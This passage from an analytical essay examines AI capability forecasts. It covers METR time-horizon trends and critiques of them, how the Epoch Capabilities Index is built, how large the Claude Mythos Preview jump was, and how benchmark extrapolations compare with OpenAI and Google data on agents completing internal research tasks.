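| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 8.0 hours | 11 hours | 37 hours |
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 9.7 hours | 15.6 hours | 93 hours |

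The three forecasts are close at first but differ nearly fivefold after a year, ranging from tasks that take a person half a week to tasks that take more than two weeks. Those are very different jobs, yet the forecasts differ only in which old models they leave out.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The slow trend from the bottom of that range gives about 10 hours after a year, and the fast trend from the top gives about 211 hours.

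Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos Preview about two months after that, so the table's first two columns can be compared with METR's results. Opus 4.6's 12 hours and Mythos Preview's 16 or more were both above all three forecasts. The fast trend came closest to these central estimates, but METR's intervals were wide enough to include even the slow trend. For Mythos Preview, the slow trend's forecast was 8.6 hours and the interval's lower limit was 8.5. Two high results are better evidence than one, but METR used the same few long tasks for both models, so any error in those tasks would have affected both results.

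Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 came from the same choice of trends. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, which Cotra raised to 24 because the recent pace might be faster. That left less than a 20% chance for anything near the fast trend's 93 hours. With the 3.6-month doubling from November, the same starting point gives about 54 hours after a year. That is also well above Cotra's range, though it is an extrapolation, not a measurement.

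### Did reinforcement learning cause the acceleration?

The popular explanation for the faster trend is that developers started putting much more compute into reinforcement learning. This fits the timing, since horizons began growing faster as the first reasoning models appeared. It also fits Epoch AI's finding that, across several measures of AI ability, progress accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check the answers to METR's tasks.

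If this explanation is right, the fast trend should be temporary, because developers can't keep multiplying RL compute by ten. Longer tasks also slow training, because the model has to finish an attempt before it receives a reward, and an attempt at a week-long task may take a lot of computation.

Greenblatt had thought it plausible that GPT-5 would have a time horizon of eight hours. When the model was released in August 2025 with a horizon of a little over two hours, Greenblatt lowered the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. If horizons doubled every 170 days, as Greenblatt then expected, they would reach two working weeks (80 hours) around the start of 2028.

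That pace turned out to be too slow, at least for the first year, so the absence of a jump by August 2025 was weaker evidence about the next year than it had seemed. Doubling every 170 days from METR's revised figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5 would give a horizon of a little under 10 hours by April 2026. Mythos Preview's estimated horizon was at least 16 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would pass 80 hours around the end of 2026, a year ahead of Greenblatt's forecast.

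In early 2026, after METR's revision, some forecasters predicted more specifically that growth would start to slow that year and return to the old seven-month doubling by 2027, once RL had no room left to grow. On this view, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave models with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have produced.

The November update counts against the first half of this prediction, because it shows no marked slowdown in 2026. Its doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly the same as the rate these forecasters expected not to last. This evidence isn't decisive, because a line fitted through many models can hide a slowdown among the latest few, and the forecasters didn't expect the doubling time to return to seven months until 2027.

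The forecasters could also have been right about RL and wrong about the horizon. The loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall much faster in February 2026. If other developers also got much better base models that year, gains from pretraining may have arrived just as the easy gains from RL ran out. Or RL may have kept working. The horizon chart would look the same in both cases, and outsiders don't have the training data to tell which happened. The difference matters for 2027 because the two sources of progress could run out at different times.

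Researchers also disagree about the shape of the trend. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes, including steady exponential growth and a version in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, and finds that they fit equally well. They diverge widely when extended. For a horizon of 125 years, steady growth gives a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033, while one accelerating curve gives July 2028 to March 2032. Nobody can build a 125-year task, so the calculation is useful mainly as a warning against predicting precise dates by extending the trend that far.

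### Clean tasks and slow humans

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a fixed way to check the answer, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and nothing changes while the model is thinking. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the situation kept changing, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Nathan Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

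METR replies that performance improved at a similar rate on the messy and tidy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messy one. It later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly. This supports using the chart to judge the speed of progress, but not taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that a model can replace an employee for a day, a reading METR explicitly rejects. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar complaint using data from OpenAI and Google, whose models manage far shorter tasks in everyday research than the extrapolations imply.

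Witkin's more serious objection is to the human completion times. METR found most of its testers through its employees' professional networks, and the original study had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most people could earn more by working slowly. The testers were also new to the work. On some problems from METR's own codebase, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

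If this last gap applied to all tasks, a 16-hour horizon measured against contractors would be between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours measured against experienced staff. But if the gap were the same for short and long tasks, it would not affect the doubling time. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach any given horizon 8 to 15 months later than the chart indicates. METR relies on this argument when it says the trend matters even if the absolute numbers are badly wrong.

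Witkin replies that the gap probably grows with task length, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose, for example, that contractors take twice as long as experts on a 10-minute task but ten times as long on a 10-hour task. If models progressed from the 10-minute task to the 10-hour task in two years, METR would record a doubling every four months. Measured in expert time, the models would have gone from five minutes to one hour, a doubling every 6.7 months, and much of the acceleration would disappear.

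Witkin's conclusion that "the METR graph cannot be saved" goes too far, because people can test some of these objections and have begun to. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks where METR had only an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%, much less than Witkin expected, though a consistent error in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

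ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger testers tended to take the harder tasks. If they did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would look slower, the opposite of Witkin's worry. Settling either point would require more information about who did which task or, better still, timing a new group of people with the relevant expertise on the long tasks.

Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers. By Witkin's count, about a third of the task families in the largest original task set have public solutions, and nearly two thirds carry some risk of contamination. METR recalculated its horizons without the 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions it lists as public. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to 7.2. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR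 thinks the model was very good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them contain.

Whatever the cause, a few tasks determined whether Opus 4.6 looked extraordinary. Its time horizon of 12 hours was ahead of even the fast trend from Opus 4.5, but a time horizon of 7.2 hours would have been almost exactly on the slow trend.

### Too few long tasks

In March 2026, METR had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often amounting to a factor of two in each direction. This affects estimates for the best models most, because those models succeed at nearly all the short tasks, leaving a handful of long ones to determine where their curve crosses 50%.

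METR tried several reasonable changes to its analysis to see how much they would move Opus 4.6's estimate:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower |
| Use another plausible curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | 25% lower |

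The last row is odd because giving the model a better record on easy tasks lowers its estimated 50% horizon. The fitting method heavily penalises a curve that predicts near-certain success on a task the model then fails, so a few careless failures on easy tasks produce a curve that falls more gently. The gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are too few long tasks to correct it. When METR removed the careless failures, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

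Errors in task lengths also push the horizon estimate up. METR calculates that 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated. But capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, so a few extremely long estimates can't explain why those horizons are so high.

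METR had already found that its software was applying a mathematical penalty that made the curves too shallow. Correcting this mistake in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Two months earlier, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, had warned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements.

Critics disagree about whether METR's 80% horizon is too high or too low. METR's alternative curves raised it by up to 100% for recent models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the true value about ten times lower than METR's, arguing that METR's number describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. A random two-hour task may be harder than that. A company that wants an 80% chance of success on whatever task comes up should therefore use the lower figure, or test the model on the company's own work.

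Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps along the chart mean equal progress. They let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The way human times were measured may partly explain this. METR watched recordings of its testers and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

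This could explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, but it can't explain the later growth, which was all above the easy stretch. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

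*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, like the degrees on a thermometer, so a claim that AI itself is improving exponentially has no clear meaning. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans at least lets a reader picture what has changed. A forecaster can predict when models will complete 40-hour software tasks without deciding whether that makes them twice as capable as models that complete 20-hour ones.

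### Tasks that need judgement

All of METR's original tasks had answers that a program could mark. Rein said this was because METR is especially worried about AI in software, cybersecurity and AI research, because developers concentrate on those areas, and because automatic marking makes the tests much easier to run. Rein accepted that the results could overestimate what models can do in other areas, but thought that if the training methods were general, developers might be able to extend them to other work fairly easily.

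In its November update, METR tested models on harder cases. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers judged none of those tests useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime sceptic of fast AI timelines, welcomed METR's new tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

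These tasks resemble an important part of AI research: deciding which experiments are worth running, often months before anyone can tell whether the choice was good. RL works best with a quick and reliable reward, so a model can become excellent at carrying out experiments while remaining mediocre at choosing them. In that case, the horizon on checkable tasks could keep doubling every few months, but forecasters couldn't use it to predict when models will be able to run a research project from start to finish.

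Judgement may also be improving quickly from a low base. GPT-2 could do almost nothing on METR's longer tasks in 2019, and a forecaster who treated that as a permanent limit would have been badly wrong. One round of tests can show how far behind models are, but METR will have to give the same tasks to later models to find out how fast they are catching up.

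## Claude Mythos Preview and the Epoch Capabilities Index: judging a jump in an undisclosed model

METR has to run each model on METR's own tasks, and the best models now succeed at most of them. Developers and evaluators also publish thousands of scores on other benchmarks, but a forecaster can't simply put these on one chart. Early models all score near zero on the hard benchmarks, later models all score near 100% on the easy ones, and models released a few years apart often have no benchmark scores in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates how hard each benchmark is and places every model on a single scale. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it didn't disclose the model's training compute or methods. Anthropic's own version of the ECI was some of the best public evidence of how unusual the model was.

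### How the index joins different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, one extra unit of ability has these effects:

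| Score before | Score after |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 96% |

The formula counts all three increases as the same amount of progress, although the first is only three percentage points and the second is 23. This is reasonable if the first and last few points on a test are the hardest to gain, but the argument over Mythos partly depends on that assumption.

The formula also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 73%, which puts B one unit above A. On a hard test, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C one unit above B. C is therefore two units above A, and A should score about 12% on the hard test.

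This example takes the slopes as given, but with real data they are unknown, so a computer adjusts every ability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out release dates and training compute, so the fit doesn't force ability to rise over time.

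The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values set the scale for every other score. The effect of one index point on a model's test score depends on the test. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

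One number can't capture everything about a model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software tests alone. The problem gets worse when the comparison includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most humans get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and score close to chance on GPQA's difficult science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests, so that version of the index uses four.

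In 2026 Epoch changed to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this makes the stated uncertainty better justified. The new method can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of 99.9% affects the results. It should matter most for the leading models, since they get the most perfect scores.

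### The trend before and after reasoning models

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 was at 2.65, and extending this trend to October 2028 put the best models at about 4.4. They converted this to a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

To test the method, they fitted a line to the models available at the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. The line was only slightly too low, which is a good result because they had deliberately picked the worst possible date, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

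Models released since the paper provide another test of its forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and are 20 points apart on the public one, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. At that rate, GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would be followed by a score of 161 on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 162.5, which is close to the forecast, though the comparison is rough because Epoch has since changed its method and added tests.

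In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning may not explain all of this difference. Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated from the data when progress accelerated, and the best fit was April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

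Epoch's scores for non-reasoning models rose faster after early 2024 than in the year before. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the record had barely moved a year later, when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5. GPT-4.5, which Epoch also classes as non-reasoning, scored 137.6 a year after that. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with a gain of 11 points. Some of the flat year may be noise, because the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. Still, something besides reasoning seems to have sped up progress in 2024. If so, a forecaster who attributes the whole change to reasoning will expect too large a slowdown when the gains from reasoning run out.

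WeirdML V2 is an exception to the acceleration. Epoch AI found that a single straight line best fitted the benchmark's results. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

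From June to the end of August 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data beat Fable 5, while the trend line rose to 165. Astra later scored 166, the value the line reached in late September. By 3 December the line had reached 168.8, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record-setting model. That interval spans more than eight months of progress at the current rate, even though the straight line has fitted the past two years well.

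### How big was the Mythos jump?

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on the company's documentation, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's numbers can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

To check whether the pace of improvement had changed, Anthropic fitted one line to the ECI scores of its models up to a chosen release and another to the scores from then on, then divided the second slope by the first. A companion page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, reports ratios for Mythos Preview between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on the release chosen. The ratio was lowest with Opus 4.5 as the chosen release, where growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and highest with Opus 4.6, where it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

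One early analysis multiplied the high figure by the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, which gave 8.6 months of ordinary progress in two months. The analyst also read the two models' scores off Anthropic's chart and found a gain of seven or eight points, which would normally have taken about six months.

The estimates are easier to compare as a lead over the old trend:

| How to measure the jump | Lead over the old trend |
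|---|---|
| Slope ratio of 4.28 over the 2 months since Opus 4.6 | 6.6 months |
| Slope ratio of 1.86 over the 4.4 months since Opus 4.5 | 3.8 months |
| Mythos's height above the old line (5.8 points, at 13.6 points a year) | 5.1 months |

The last row uses figures that Anthropic later published in its Opus 4.7 documentation. The slope ratios differ by more than a factor of two, but Mythos is roughly four to seven months ahead of schedule by all three methods. That is a large lead for one model, though a much less dramatic claim than a fourfold acceleration.

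The ratio is high mostly because it divides by a short time. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the ratio would have been half as large. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had an early version, would have made it nearly 14, but a fair comparison would then also have to count Opus 4.6 from the date staff first had it.

The scores are uncertain too. On the public index, the 90% interval for Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which is more than the 5.8 points by which Mythos exceeded Anthropic's trend. Anthropic has far more tests, but most were too easy for Mythos, and easy tests measure a strong model poorly. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 52% takes 0.08 units of ability, while going from 96% to 98% takes 0.71. Two extra percentage points near the top of a test therefore raise the estimated ability about nine times as much as two in the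 middle, whether they come from a better model or from luck.

False alarms are common with this kind of analysis. When Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress at a steady pace, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under the worst conditions. Anthropic used a different method, but it also had to estimate the new slope from two or three models.

### Three explanations and what came next

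The jump may have come from training a larger model. Leaks described Mythos as the first of a new tier above Opus, and Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's supply of chips that training had taken about 10^27 calculations. That is close to the long-run trend for the industry's largest runs, so it would have been a big step for Anthropic but not an extraordinary one for the field. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers and kept the details secret. Both explanations could be true, since a company planning a large run has a good reason to improve its methods first.

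The jump could also have been the start of a lasting acceleration. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company thought this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs compute for experiments. It said that earlier models had not contributed significantly to Mythos. If so, AI assistance couldn't explain the jump, though it might speed up the development of Mythos's successors.

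Anthropic may instead have tuned the model to the abilities its own tests measure. This would inflate Mythos's score on the internal index, but it would have inflated Opus 4.6's score too, so it explains the jump only if Anthropic did much more tuning for Mythos. Naam converted the result to the public scale with help from a Claude model and found a smaller jump, but at least one of the converted scores didn't match Epoch's published figure, so this is weak evidence for tuning. METR's estimate of Mythos's time horizon counts against tuning, because it was also ahead of trend and came from METR's own tasks.

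These explanations led to very different forecasts for the best Claude model six months later:

| What happens after Mythos | Gain over Mythos in six months |
|---|---|
| Progress returns to the old line | 1.0 point |
| The old pace continues from Mythos's level | 6.8 points |
| Growth stays at 28.8 points a year | 14.4 points |
| Growth stays at 67.4 points a year | 33.7 points |

A single large run that brought later gains forward would produce the pattern in the first row. A permanent move to larger models would produce the pattern in the second, with smaller models staying on the old trend line. If tuning caused the jump, the internal index could follow any pattern, but outside tests would show a smaller jump.

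Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was only 1.0 point above Anthropic's previous trend line. This fits the idea that Mythos was ahead because of its size. It is weak evidence for or against a lasting acceleration, because Anthropic must have developed most of Opus 4.7 before Mythos could help.

Fable 5 was a better test. If Claude models had kept gaining 67.4 points a year from Opus 4.6's public score of 155, the best of them would have scored about 178 by 9 June. It would have scored 165 at 28.8 points a year, and 160 at the general trend of 14 points a year. Fable 5 scored 162.5, which rules out the first forecast and is halfway between the other two. Fable 5.1 later scored 164, nine points above Opus 4.6, or about eight months of progress on the general trend.

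Part of Anthropic's rapid improvement was catching up. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, about four points below the trend for the best models from any company. Fable 5 was half a point above that trend. Between the two models, Anthropic's best public score rose 23 points a year, while the trend rose 14 points a year. Readers can't tell from a chart of one company's models whether that company is catching up or the whole field is speeding up.

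The best explanation of the public evidence is therefore that Anthropic had been slightly behind and then built a larger model, though a milder acceleration could also have started around the same time. According to Globaia, METR's November estimate of the trend in Anthropic's internal index was higher than Anthropic's published estimate, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Public scores can't show whether those models continue the jump.

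### Estimating models that METR hasn't tested

METR's evaluations take time, so forecasters have tried to predict a new model's time horizon from the scores its developer publishes at launch. Some evidence supports this approach. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

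In February 2026, one forecaster applied this approach to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, two new models with few published scores. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch's data, re-estimated every model's ability from ten hard tests, and fitted a line to eight models with known time horizons. The line closely matched the latest of those models. The forecaster's Twitter followers had guessed time horizons of 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 hours for Codex.

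The estimate for Codex agreed with the followers, but the estimate for Opus was far higher, largely because of one excellent score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published the scores that made its model look good, and guessed 8.7 hours instead.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of results, including an even more impressive one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding it changed the estimates for Opus and Codex, although nothing about either model had changed. Because the method estimates abilities and difficulties together, Gemini's result made ARC-AGI-2 look easier, so Opus got less credit for doing well on it. SWE-Bench Pro, a software test on which Codex had a score and Opus did not, now looked harder. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, and Gemini led with 11 hours.

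METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so distrusting the high figure made the forecast worse. But without the public tasks, METR's estimate fell to 7.2 hours, and by that measure the forecast of 8.7 hours was a good guess. A forecaster with three or four chosen scores can roughly estimate a model's time horizon, but shouldn't use that estimate to rank models that are close together.

The early analysis of Mythos used a similar conversion, based on the assumption that time horizons would speed up by the same factor as the index, 4.28. This gave an estimate of 87 hours for Mythos, up from 12 for Opus 4.6 and well above 55 hours, the top of METR's wide interval for Mythos. On the line that Ho and colleagues fitted, a gain of 7.5 points multiplies the time horizon by 3.2, to about 38 hours, if Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch's.

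In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) developed a more systematic method that uses results on individual tasks instead of average benchmark scores. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it. On METR's 170 original tasks, difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the time people needed, and explained 81% of the variation in that logarithm. A task one unit more difficult took people about 2.3 times as long. They could use this relationship to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed. They found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

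This avoids much of the cherry-picking problem, because the team ran many of the tests itself. It doesn't help with tasks that no current model can do, which are the ones a forecaster would most like to use for the next model. If all models fail a task, their results show that it is hard but not how hard, and the team left such tasks out on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.

### Do points on the scale have equal value?

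So far, calling Mythos a big jump has meant that it gained many points in a short time. But Gregory Lewis, then working with the research group Forethought, argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI ability has equal units. Nobody has shown that going from 140 to 150 on the index is the same increase in capability as going from 150 to 160.

The spacing between models on the index comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose. Suppose three successive models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. If we square every ability and difficulty, the abilities become 1, 4 and 9, and progress seems to speed up. If we take square roots instead, they become 1, 1.4 and 1.7, and progress seems to slow down. With a suitable change to the curve, all three versions predict the same test scores, so no amount of test data can show which is right.

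METR's time horizon is measured in hours, but Lewis thinks it has the same problem. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. If capability is proportional to hours, the update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was an ordinary step of just over one doubling. Few people would accept the first description, but the choice of a logarithmic scale doesn't follow from the data.

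Lewis also thinks the acceleration of 2024 could come from the tests. Around that time, researchers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, the abilities developers were training. Lewis calculates that the newer tests separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older tests do. METR's tasks change in a similar way, from very short ones to longer, multi-step ones, so both measures could show an acceleration because they share a flaw.

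The best reply is that a forecaster rarely needs to know how much capability a point represents. Epoch AI accepts that an index value is abstract on its own, and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. Anyone can therefore check a forecast of 170 against actual test results. "Ahead of schedule" can also be given a clear meaning by measuring it in time. Until Mythos, a straight line on Anthropic's index had predicted fairly well when the company's models would reach each level, and Mythos reached its level about five months earlier than the line predicted. That would be true even if a point at 160 represented twice as much capability as a point at 130.

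The strength of this reply depends on whether Mythos would still look early on a different curve. Test designers sometimes replace the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, which has thinner tails. On that curve, going from 90% to 96% counts for about three quarters as much as going from 50% to 73%, while the logistic curve counts them equally. In the worst case for Mythos, all of its gains came near the top of the tests and all earlier gains came in the middle. Its gain of about eight points since Opus 4.6 would then shrink to about six, and its lead would fall from five months to about three and a half. A reasonable alternative curve can therefore shrink the surprise but doesn't remove it. New benchmarks are not much of a problem here either, since the comparison covers only two months.

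The reply is weaker for longer periods. Most of the useful tests changed between 2023 and 2026, so a faster rise on the index could mean that models improved faster, that the new tests suited them better, or both. WeirdML V2 avoids some of this problem because it is a single test, and it showed no acceleration. That result is consistent with both Lewis's explanation and Epoch's, which is that developers had not trained for the test's conditions. The natural way to decide between them would be to give every model since GPT-4 the same tests, but most of the old models would score near zero on the hard tests and most of the new ones would score near 100% on the easy tests. This is why Epoch had to join different tests together.

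## Company research tasks: comparing the extrapolations with everyday work

A forecaster can correctly predict the next model's benchmark scores and still misjudge how much work people can hand to it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how their models did in the companies' own research, and Epoch AI tried to give parts of its work to the leading models. All three found models much less reliable than most readers would expect from the time horizon chart, though some of the gap comes from measuring the work differently.

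### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, then estimated how often agents completed them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
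|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

This spread makes the rise since March harder to interpret. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else. If monitoring grew from 0% of their tasks in March to 39% in October, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better models and better choices of task could both explain the increase.

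Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. Suppose agents complete 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give them equal numbers of each, so overall success is 55%. The agents then improve to 95% and 40%. Encouraged by this, researchers give them harder work, so that 80% of the tasks are hard, and overall success falls to 51%. OpenAI could separate these effects by saving a sample of its March tasks and giving the same sample to every later model.

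The success rate also depends on what counts as success. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an earlier OpenAI report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Counting only the tasks agents finished alone would therefore cut the number of successes by more than half. The Rundown AI noted that the charts in that September report also left out uncertain outcomes. If agents succeed at 40 tasks, fail at 40, and have uncertain outcomes on another 20, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports don't form a single series.

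### Where the 33-fold gap comes from

Naam used the figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. At 80% success, benchmarks imply time horizons for the two companies' models that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon speeds up its own development, are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as long as Google's.

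Naam got the benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. For the frontier on 1 September, this gave 26.7 hours at 80% success, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal figures for the smaller ratios, the benchmark horizons for the companies' own models were about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

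Google's figures come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The companion *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It adds that Google is automating some components of the work, with humans still involved.

Agents can complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and still have an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes, because requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon much shorter. If we take the middle of OpenAI's two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's S-shaped curve through the October results, the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes, which is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply.

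The 80% horizon is also a fragile estimate because agents failed more than half the time in both groups, so the curve has to be extended far beyond the data to reach tasks they would complete 80% of the time. If they had completed 32% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the estimate would have been 28 minutes. Success rates on tasks of ten or twenty minutes would be much better evidence.

The benchmark side of the ratio is also uncertain. METR's time horizons at 50% success are usually about five times those at 80%, so 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to about 33 hours at 50%, and 26.7 hours corresponds to more than 130. Both are well above 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May. So the ratios compare the companies' work with an extrapolation from benchmarks rather than with a measurement. That is a fair criticism of people who publish such extrapolations, but it doesn't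 show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

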